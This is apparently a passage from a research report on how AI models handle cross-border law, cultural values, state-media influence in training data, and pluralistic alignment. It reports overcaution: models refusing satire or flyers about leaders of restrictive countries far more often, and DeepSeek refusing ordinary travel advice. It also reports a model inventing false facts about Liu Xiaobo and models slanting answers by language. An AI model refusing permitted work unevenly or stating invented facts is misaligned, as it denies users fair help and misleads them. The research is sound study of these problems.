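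These courts disagreed less than the results suggest. In *Equustek* the Canadian majority stressed that the order did not suppress speech of obvious value, and that other countries were unlikely to object to stopping a seller like this one. Neither point applies to satire about a king, which many countries protect. If a Thai court ordered an AI company to stop its model from mocking the king, *LICRA v Yahoo* would be the better precedent, and the block would apply only in Thailand.

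### Geographic blocking

A company that wants to apply a country's restrictions only within that country needs to know where each user is. It usually looks up the user's internet address in a database that links addresses to countries. This is cheap and works for most people, but it fails when someone uses a virtual private network to send their internet traffic through another country. A user in Sydney whose connection appears to come from Bangkok would get the filter meant for Thailand, and a user in Bangkok can avoid that filter by appearing to be elsewhere.

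Locating users can be harder for AI developers than it was for Yahoo, because many people reach a model through another firm's app, and the developer may see only the IP address of that firm's server. If a travel app runs on servers in Virginia, all its customers can appear to be in the United States. Unless the app's operator passes on each user's country, the developer's filter applies US rules to customers in other countries.

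The user in Sydney can also post the satire where people in Thailand will read it, and a filter based on the user's location will not stop that. To prevent it, the developer would have to make the model refuse to write the satire at all.

### Whether models find and apply the right law

Language is an even worse clue to which country's law applies than an internet address, but models seem to rely on it. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, with three different system prompts. An annotator labelled each of the 2,520 answers by the country whose rules it was based on.

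When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Without a system prompt, the models were more cautious and many gave general answers or compared several countries, but the same pattern appeared in all seven models. Someone working in Germany who asks about unemployment benefits could therefore get a fluent explanation of the Chinese system if they ask in Chinese, or the American one if they ask in English.

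The prompts were bare phrases, so these percentages show what happens when the user's location is missing. Real users often mention where they are, so we can't infer from the percentages how often people get the wrong country's law. Wang and Suresh recommend that the system ask for the location, or say at the start which country's rules its answer assumes. Asking every time would annoy people, but one question about a tax return is worth asking to get the right country's tax law.

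Knowing which country's law applies is only useful if the model can keep that law apart from others. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) tests this with 6,149 questions on the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

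GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time when the question named one jurisdiction, but when it had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its own conclusion from a list, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100% to 40.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 98.3% to 86.9%. Models also had trouble citing the law behind their answers, which makes correct answers harder to check. GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 for citations on the easier questions.

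The low matching scores may exaggerate how often models confuse one jurisdiction's law with another's. Three models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to agree on each answer before a question entered the benchmark, yet their successors failed more than half of the matching questions, which is strange. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction about half the time, which suggests that when it failed a question, it usually got all three jurisdictions wrong. Trouble with the task's format could explain that pattern at least as well as confusion between German and Californian law. The screening probably also raised the near-perfect scores, since it removed questions on which the models disagreed.

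No published evaluation appears to test how well a model chooses which country's law to apply after it detects a location. Such a test would present a case with a user in one country, a server in another and an affected person in a third, then check whether the model chose the right law and applied it correctly. Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately systems determine jurisdiction. Until someone runs one, it is hard to verify a developer's claim that its model "complies with applicable law" for any request that crosses a border.

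### Outdated and conflicting rules

Even a system that picks the right country can apply a law that no longer exists. Germany used to punish insults to foreign heads of state. In 2016 Turkey's president invoked that law against Jan Böhmermann, a German comedian who had read out an obscene poem about him, and Germany abolished the offence from the start of 2018. People wrote a great deal about the case while the law was still in force, so a model that relies on its training text could easily learn the old rule. A legal database solves this only if someone keeps it current, and Kolt and colleagues point out that the tests need updating too.

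Two countries' current laws can conflict in ways that better information won't resolve. For example, an American warrant can require a company to hand over data that EU law forbids it to transfer. An AI agent managing the data can't comply with both, however carefully it weighs the connecting factors. It should stop and refer the matter to a person, who can challenge the warrant in court or ask the two governments to resolve the conflict.

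### When one region's rule applies everywhere

If a developer can't separate its users by country, a simple way to stay within the law is to allow only what every country permits. The strictest rule on each subject then applies to everyone, so adding a country can only narrow what the model may write.

A labelling rule in the EU's AI Act is a recent example of a regional rule spreading worldwide. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that supply generative AI in the EU to mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Anthropic complies by watermarking Claude's text worldwide. Where several words would do equally well, a secret key determines which one the model picks, leaving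 a pattern that readers can't see but anyone with the key can detect.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company applies the watermark globally because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". This may change, since the company says it will keep evaluating other approaches. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark works at the model level and covers text that customers obtain through other companies' cloud services.

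Companies also have a legal reason to mark text from outside Europe. The AI Act covers foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU, and a company can't know where a paragraph written in Sydney will end up.

People outside Europe lose little from this, because Anthropic's own tests found that the watermark had no effect on the quality of Claude's text, and it doesn't identify the user. They would lose much more from a worldwide ban on mocking the Thai king, which would take away something their own law allows. A developer that can't yet confine a rule to one region can therefore reasonably apply a harmless rule everywhere, but it should not do the same with a restriction on speech.

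## The values and political biases models have before local adaptation

A model with no local rules still leans towards some answers, because it learned from what particular people wrote and from ratings that particular people gave. A developer therefore can't stay out of disputes between cultures just by offering the same model everywhere. Researchers measure these leanings by giving models opinion surveys that people in many countries have already answered, and by asking political questions while changing only the language or the country.

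### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, along with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They put the questions to a model from Anthropic, where they worked, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched each country's shares.

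The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. If P is the model's set of answers, Q is the country's and M is the average of the two, then:

similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

Here D(P‖M) is the sum, over all options, of p × log₂(p/m), where p and m are an option's shares in P and M. Identical answers score 1, and answers with no overlap score 0.

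Suppose a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time. In one country 70% of people answer yes, and in another 20% do.

| Step | Country answering 70/30 | Country answering 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of model and country (M) | 65/35 | 40/60 |
| D(P‖M) | 0.0078 | 0.1170 |
| D(Q‖M) | 0.0081 | 0.1320 |
| Mean of the two | 0.0079 | 0.1245 |
| Distance (square root of the mean) | 0.089 | 0.353 |
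| Similarity | 0.91 | 0.65 |

A country's overall score is its average over all the questions. The score doesn't show the direction of a difference. A country split 50/50 would also get 0.91 here, although its share of yes answers is lower than the model's and the 70/30 country's is higher. The formula also ignores the order of the options, so confusing "agree strongly" with "agree" can lower the score as much as confusing "agree strongly" with "disagree strongly".

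The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its training text was mostly in English, and the people who rated its answers were mostly North American. But even the most similar countries could differ greatly from the model on a single question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians surveyed chose the economy.

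Translating the questions did not solve this. Asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

A country's figures are also averages, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge. A model could match Turkey's average exactly and still be far from the views of both religious and secular Turks.

Later tests of other models found similar results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the values of five GPT models closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured individualism, the tendency to put a person's own goals ahead of the family's or group's, in more recent models. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 was 0.92 points more individualist than World Values Survey respondents in the same countries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.89 points more, and Gemini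 2.5 Flash was 0.46 points more. The gap depended partly on the question and the country, but the average of 0.76 held up after accounting for both. This lean could affect the advice a model gives someone who asks whether to take a job far from their elderly parents.

High similarity scores can also mislead. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose actual values are also near the middle would therefore score well even if the model had learned little about it.

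### How much the format of the question matters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the use of survey questions to measure models' values. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Without changing what the questions meant, they reversed the order of the options or changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's full wording. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

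Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and concluded that it valued the lives of some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they gave the model no neutral option. When they added one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

They also tested whether a few values predict the rest. They tried to sort countries into the groups that all six cultural dimensions would produce, using only one or two of the six, and did little better than chance with both people's survey answers and models' answers. A model that gives individualist advice about careers may therefore give quite traditional answers about religion.

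Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such surveys are fundamentally invalid, and large, repeated differences are more credible than small ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average individualism gap of 0.76 points becomes 0.19, well above the 0.114 benchmark. Gemini's gap is about 0.115 on the same scale, so a change of format might remove it. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ. The general lean towards rich, English-speaking countries also appears in studies with different questions and models, but a ranking that puts Canada slightly ahead of Australia means very little.

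Some researchers now routinely vary the wording of their prompts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests models on ten survey questions, each with ten versions of the system prompt for each tone, and averages the results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd wording, but it doesn't make the model consistent, and a user gets only one answer.

### Chinese state media in the training data

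Comparisons avoid much of the format problem if they keep the question the same and change one thing at a time. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in several of the six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*. They investigated whether governments that control their own media also influence AI models through the media text the models learn from.

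The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for Chinese-language documents that matched state-scripted news articles or articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. According to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, this material was 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

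Companies could have removed such documents before training their models, and they seldom publish what they used. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether the models could complete them. They did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the material, but it doesn't show that the material affected their political answers.

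Researchers tested that effect directly by further training Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's leaders, institutions or politics than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. After training on 64,000 articles, a model that had previously called China an autocracy called it a democracy.

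The strongest causal evidence in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled what text they added. Scripted news, other state media and general Chinese web text all made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the content of the scripted news adds to it. The effect also spread to answers in other languages and scripts, especially Japanese and traditional Chinese.

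The experiment can't show how strongly the same articles influence a commercial model. Recently added documents affect a model more, as Good Authority notes, and a developer would normally mix state media with a huge amount of other text.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affects commercial models, those models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said the answer depends on how you define democracy.

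Waight and colleagues tested this with many questions. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. Language made no meaningful difference for questions that weren't about China, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese. When AI models judged the answers, they rated the Chinese one more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions.

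These audits show that answers change with the language, but they can't show that state media is the reason. Chinese-language text might be more favourable to the government partly because some of its authors sincerely support it, and post-training might also differ between languages.

The researchers then compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their official language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models described its government more favourably in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little. Waight and colleagues say this result is only correlational. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, or stronger habits of politeness towards leaders.

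The six studies make a good case that state control of media influences models, but they don't show that any government intended it. Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models, although they now have more reason to.

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that asking a model questions in Russian did not make its answers resemble those of Russians. That study compared the answers with public opinion, while Waight and colleagues later measured how favourable a model's answers were to governments. The findings are compatible because switching to the local language can make answers more favourable to the government without making them more like the public's.

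### Results for newer models

The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, and companies had largely retired the audited models by the time the paper appeared, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Each answered 828 political questions about six countries in Chinese and in English. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

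A model can show little difference between languages and still be biased in both. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were also very favourable to China, describing the country's legal system as fundamentally fair and just. *Cross-Model Audit* corrects for this by comparing different models in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

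*Cross-National Audit* shows that the 37-country pattern also held for the newer models. But the team changed how it handled refusals. In the original studies, the judges treated a refusal like any other answer, and it usually lost to a real answer in the other language. The follow-up excludes every question that a model refused in either language. This measures tone more cleanly but hides any bias in what the model refuses to discuss. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the 37-country test, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

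In the Chinese and English test, some refusals to answer questions about leaders outside China cited a policy of non-interference. DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake about the Saudi flyer.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases, though differences in testing may explain some of the increase. The team told the new models to continue the text without commentary, allowed them longer replies and accepted a match anywhere in the reply. The older models' shorter replies gave them fewer chances to match. The result still suggests that developers have not removed this material from their training data.

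### Refusals to criticise governments

Unlike the language audits, the Oversight Board's test kept the language the same and changed the country. In its July 2026 report, the ten models refused requests for flyers and limericks an average of 34% of the time for restrictive jurisdictions and 14% for permissive ones, but the rates varied widely between models. The Board describes eight of the models individually.

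| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The first five models account for about three quarters of the overall gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Anthropic's models also account for much of Taiwan's surprisingly high refusal rate, since Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan. Google's two models had very different results, which suggests that a developer can avoid the gap.

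The Board also tested whether the gap could be due to chance. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and the people or institutions criticised, the odds of a refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. (Odds compare refusals with answers, so this doesn't mean 8.63 times as many refusals.) Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.10, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Asking each question five times does little to reduce that uncertainty, because there were only ten jurisdictions.

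The gap appeared only in requests for flyers and limericks. For both groups, models refused 41% of the Board's requests for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or institution and over 90% of requests involving violence. A general reluctance to discuss restrictive countries therefore can't explain the gap.

When models did give opinions, they were more likely to support permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Concern for safety may explain much of this apparent contradiction. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of similar answers about permissive governments. DeepSeek-V3 stood out because all 60 of its opinions about China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

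Caution about a protester's safety may partly explain the refusals in the flyer test, which weakens the test as evidence of censorship abroad. The Board sent its requests from an internet address in Australia, but the prompt said there was a protest in the country concerned and didn't mention Australia. A model could easily have taken the user for a demonstrator in Bangkok, who would face real danger. The limerick prompt is a better test because it mentioned no protest, and models generally refused limericks less often than flyers. The flyer results are still a problem for users in Brisbane, even if caution explains part of them.

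The Board tested the models through developer interfaces, so people using the companies' own apps might see different behaviour. It used AI classifiers to identify refusals, and their labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time. Measurement error is therefore a minor concern compared with the small number of countries and prompts tested.

Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the effects, even without deliberate censorship. When Osmonbekov asked the developers for comment, Meta declined, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research, and its model was among those with a large gap.

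### Questions that China censors

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to five models from the United States and four from China, where the law explicitly requires developers to restrict political content. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events the Chinese government had censored on social media. Each model answered the questions in multiple separate conversations, in some cases 100 or more.

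Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the questions when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. One Chinese model also described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range.

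A false answer can do more harm than a refusal, because someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt it.

Pan and Xu considered causes other than state pressure. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. If the training text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should have mattered most. Weaker technology or different customers might also explain the gap between Chinese and American models, although these would be expected to affect harmless subjects too, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

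These comparisons make government pressure a likely cause, but they don't prove it. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and that the other causes may still contribute. ChatGLM came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than later Chinese models. That fits the explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

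The questions date from June 2023, and most concern subjects that the government is known to suppress, so the refusal rates don't describe everyday use. But models can refuse ordinary questions too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

The American models' low refusal rates here are compatible with the Oversight Board's results because the tasks were different. Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, while the Board asked models to write political material. A model can explain who Liu Xiaobo was but refuse to make a flyer against the Chinese government.

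### Whether an unadapted model is neutral

These models are not neutral if neutrality means treating all users alike. If two neighbours in Sydney ask the same model about China's government, one in Chinese and one in English, the one who asks in Chinese is likely to get a more favourable answer. Neither would notice, because they wouldn't normally see each other's answers.

A developer might instead define neutrality as taking no side. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic reports a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest gap of the eight models in the table. A model that declines to write a flyer about some leaders but not others helps the leaders it protects, even though declining expresses no opinion.

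Aiming for the world's average opinion wouldn't make a model neutral either. On the choice between democracy and the economy, an answer halfway between the American and Russian figures would represent neither country. Averaging would also require someone to choose how much weight to give large countries, small countries and the minorities within them.

Models' answers to survey questions tend to resemble those of people in rich, English-speaking countries, while their answers to political questions in some local languages favour the government. Making a model "less Western" therefore can't fix both biases. Training it on more text from a country without a free press may teach it more about how people there live, but may also teach it the government's account of itself.

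## Adapting one model to different cultures

Suppose a developer wants one model for the two countries compared earlier, where 70% of people in the first and 20% in the second answer yes to the same question. If the developer pools equal numbers of people from each country, 45% answer yes and 55% answer no, which matches neither country. A model that always gave the pool's more common answer would answer no to everyone, although most people in the first country answer yes.

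In post-training, developers typically train a model towards the answers that raters prefer on average. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that this treats disagreement between people as noise. They call for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with different values.

Pooled figures can also hide mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model can match a whole population perfectly and still be wrong about every group in it. A model that answered yes 20% of the time for the first country and 70% for the second would have them backwards, but its overall figure would still be 45%.

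### Three aims for a pluralistic model

Suppose a user asks whether to take in her mother, who can no longer live alone, or find her a care home. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a model could respect people's disagreement about this.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. Someone still has to decide how wide the range should be, and if they make it too wide, the model gives fringe views too much weight.

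Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a religion, a moral theory or a group's values. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. A broad label such as "Asian values" can also lead to stereotyped answers.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. This is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice, since two sisters asking the same question about their mother could get opposite recommendations by chance.

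| Aim | Reply to the user | Use in a system that makes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Describes living together, paid help at home and a care home, with people's reasons for each | Showing officials the options before they set a rule |
| Steerable | Reasons from a view the user has stated, such as a duty to look after one's parents | Applying a rule that an authorised body has chosen |
| Distributional | Recommends living together as often as the population does | Estimating how the public would answer a question about the rule |

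Steering works best when a city uses AI to allocate subsidised care-home places, because the city council can adopt a rule and the system can apply it to everyone. Each family needs one outcome, so the system can't give a range of answers, and matching the spread of answers in the population would turn the decision into a lottery. With steering, the disagreement about values has to be settled in the council, where residents can at least vote on it.

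The city would also need to check how the system reaches its decisions. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on organisations' decision policies and found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. A care system could get most cases right while relying on the assumption that daughters will look after their parents, which would matter a great deal to the families whose cases it got wrong.

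### Five methods of adaptation

Localisation means changing a system's language, content or behaviour for one country or community. A developer can do this at several stages, from choosing the text a model first learns from to supplying information with a single question.

| Method | What goes in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| More local text | Writing from the country or in its language | What the model knows and its habits in every conversation |
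| Preference training | Choices between answers by people in different countries | Which answers the model favours |
| Naming the culture | A line in the prompt, such as the user's country | The current conversation |
| Community models | A separate model or add-on for each community | Which model answers, or how the system combines several answers |
| Retrieval | Norms or judgements from a database | The current answer |

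### More local text

Training models on local text has had disappointing results. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six general ones, including GPT-4o, using national surveys and questions about customs and etiquette. The Indian models' answers were no closer to Indians' answers than the general models' were. On values, the average American's answers were closer to Indians' answers than those of any Indian model. In a separate study with 115 Indian users, writing suggestions from both kinds of model made essays more Western or more exotic.

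Some of the Indian models were adapted from general ones, but evidence from Japan makes it less likely that starting from a foreign model fully explains the problem. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) found that training an existing model further on Japanese is about as cost-efficient as training one from scratch, even for cultural understanding.

Later training may be part of the problem. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets, many of them used in training. About 65% of the general web text had cultural content, compared with 12% to 18% of two post-training datasets and under 1% of a dataset for teaching reasoning. These figures are rough because people who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as cultural, but that disagreement alone can't explain such a large drop.

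Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on a small multilingual model. One was to train the finished model further on only the cultural part of a post-training dataset. Its score on NormAd, a test of etiquette in different countries, rose by just 0.2 percentage points, and its maths score fell by 5. The other remedy was to keep the whole dataset and add labels for culture, place, subject and so on. A model trained with the labels scored 8 points higher on NormAd than one trained without them, with no loss in maths, but 1 point lower on a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

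### Preferences from many countries

In preference training, people choose between answers and the model learns to favour the kind they choose. This can't teach the model to prefer an answer that nobody was shown. If a grieving person would like a reply that draws on their faith, but all the options are secular, their choice won't reveal that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose between four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. People disagreed widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their replies leaned towards secular values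 and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Researchers usually get replies for people to compare by sampling a model several times, but these replies tend to be similar. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four replies together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

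Another option is to start from existing surveys. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 training examples. Each example contains a request, a reply that fits the person's answers and a reply that doesn't. They then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

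To test these versions, they used 900 dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy, and compared the models' scores with those of managers in each country. Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Paid human judges also compared replies from the trained and original models without knowing which model had written which. They chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, while Brazil's 58% could be due to chance. The judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the improvement would probably be less noticeable in everyday use.

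The trained versions were still much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between countries. A different training method kept 30%.

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports the same kind of loss after training six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Agreement with people's answers rose in every model, by up to 11.9 points. But the models also gave more similar answers when playing people from different countries. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

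The way researchers score agreement may explain why these two results occur together. In a country where 70% of people say yes, a model that always says yes will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that says yes 70% of the time, as the population does, will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A developer who picks the model with the highest agreement will therefore tend to get one that repeats the majority's answer. Zhang and colleagues also suspect a deeper cause, which is that training seems to compress many cultures into a few internal patterns.

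### Naming the culture in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the model where the user is from. In the *PLURAL* experiment, this reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be due to chance. Larger models change their answers more when a country is named, but not always in the right direction.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit of individualism in three commercial models, tested their advice on ten personal dilemmas, including arranged marriage and an eldest child going abroad. The models' advice to Nigerians was 1.85 points more individualist than local survey answers, on a five-point scale. Japan was the exception. The advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points less individualist than local survey answers, which were the most individualist of the ten countries, probably because the models had learned an old stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

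These gaps are only approximate, because the survey questions didn't match the dilemmas closely. For instance, the audit compared advice about arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce. It also found that switching to the local language while still naming the country made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. So a developer can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

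A prompt can bring a model's average answer closer to a culture's values and still misrepresent the people in that culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture in the prompt brought models closer to these people's values, but the models' answers still varied less than the people's did and reflected some subgroups more than others.

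### Community models and retrieval

A developer could also give each community its own model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a 2024 design in which a general model works with several smaller ones that each represent a community, and another model summarises their answers. For the question about the user's mother, one community model might stress a child's duty and another the mother's independence. *CuMA* (2026) proposes a lighter version that adds separate cultural modules to a single model.

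This makes it easier to see whose views went into an answer, but the system can't represent a community that has no model. Wu and Bodhwani add that giving each model equal weight makes the result depend on how the designer divides people up. If a designer splits one community's model into two, that community's influence can double even though no one's views have changed.

The country versions in *PLURAL* are a test of this approach, since each was a separate model trained only on one country's data. They still ended up much alike. Using separate models therefore doesn't guarantee different values, at least when the models start from the same base and go through similar training.

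Retrieval looks up relevant local judgements when a user asks a question and leaves the model unchanged. Wu and Bodhwani describe SPICA, a system that retrieves examples of a group's preferences and places them in the prompt. People can inspect and correct the database without any retraining.

The contents of the database probably matter a lot. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues tried something close to retrieval by giving the model each country's scores on the nine cultural dimensions. The model often did no better than with no information, even though they used the same scores to grade it. A high score for family loyalty is hard to translate into advice about a particular mother. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in people, whose answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted their priorities in concrete situations. Their dataset includes more than 20,000 principles that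 participants gave for specific topics. These would be better material for retrieval, though a system built on them would need its own test.

### Choosing the principles that stay the same

As models get better at adapting to different cultures, it becomes more urgent to decide what a developer should refuse to adapt. *PLURAL* deliberately preserves what survey respondents said, so if someone thought men had more right to a job than women, the training examples defend that view. Training hardly changed the models' scores on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training counteracted the new training. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether a closer match to respondents' views would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

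*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a hierarchy in which universal values limit national and industry values, which in turn limit an organisation's values. A country's customs could then shape advice about care homes but not excuse abuse in them. The hierarchy doesn't settle which values are universal, and it leaves out individuals' values.

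In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people with different religions and moral theories could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. It is more stable than a truce because people support the principles on moral grounds and would keep to them even if their own group became strong enough to impose its views.

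Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers need to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, not the true morality. He considered human rights a possible basis, since several traditions justify them in their own ways. A Confucian, a Catholic and a secular liberal could all agree that nobody should abandon a frail parent, though their reasons might be filial duty, the sanctity of life and individual dignity, respectively.

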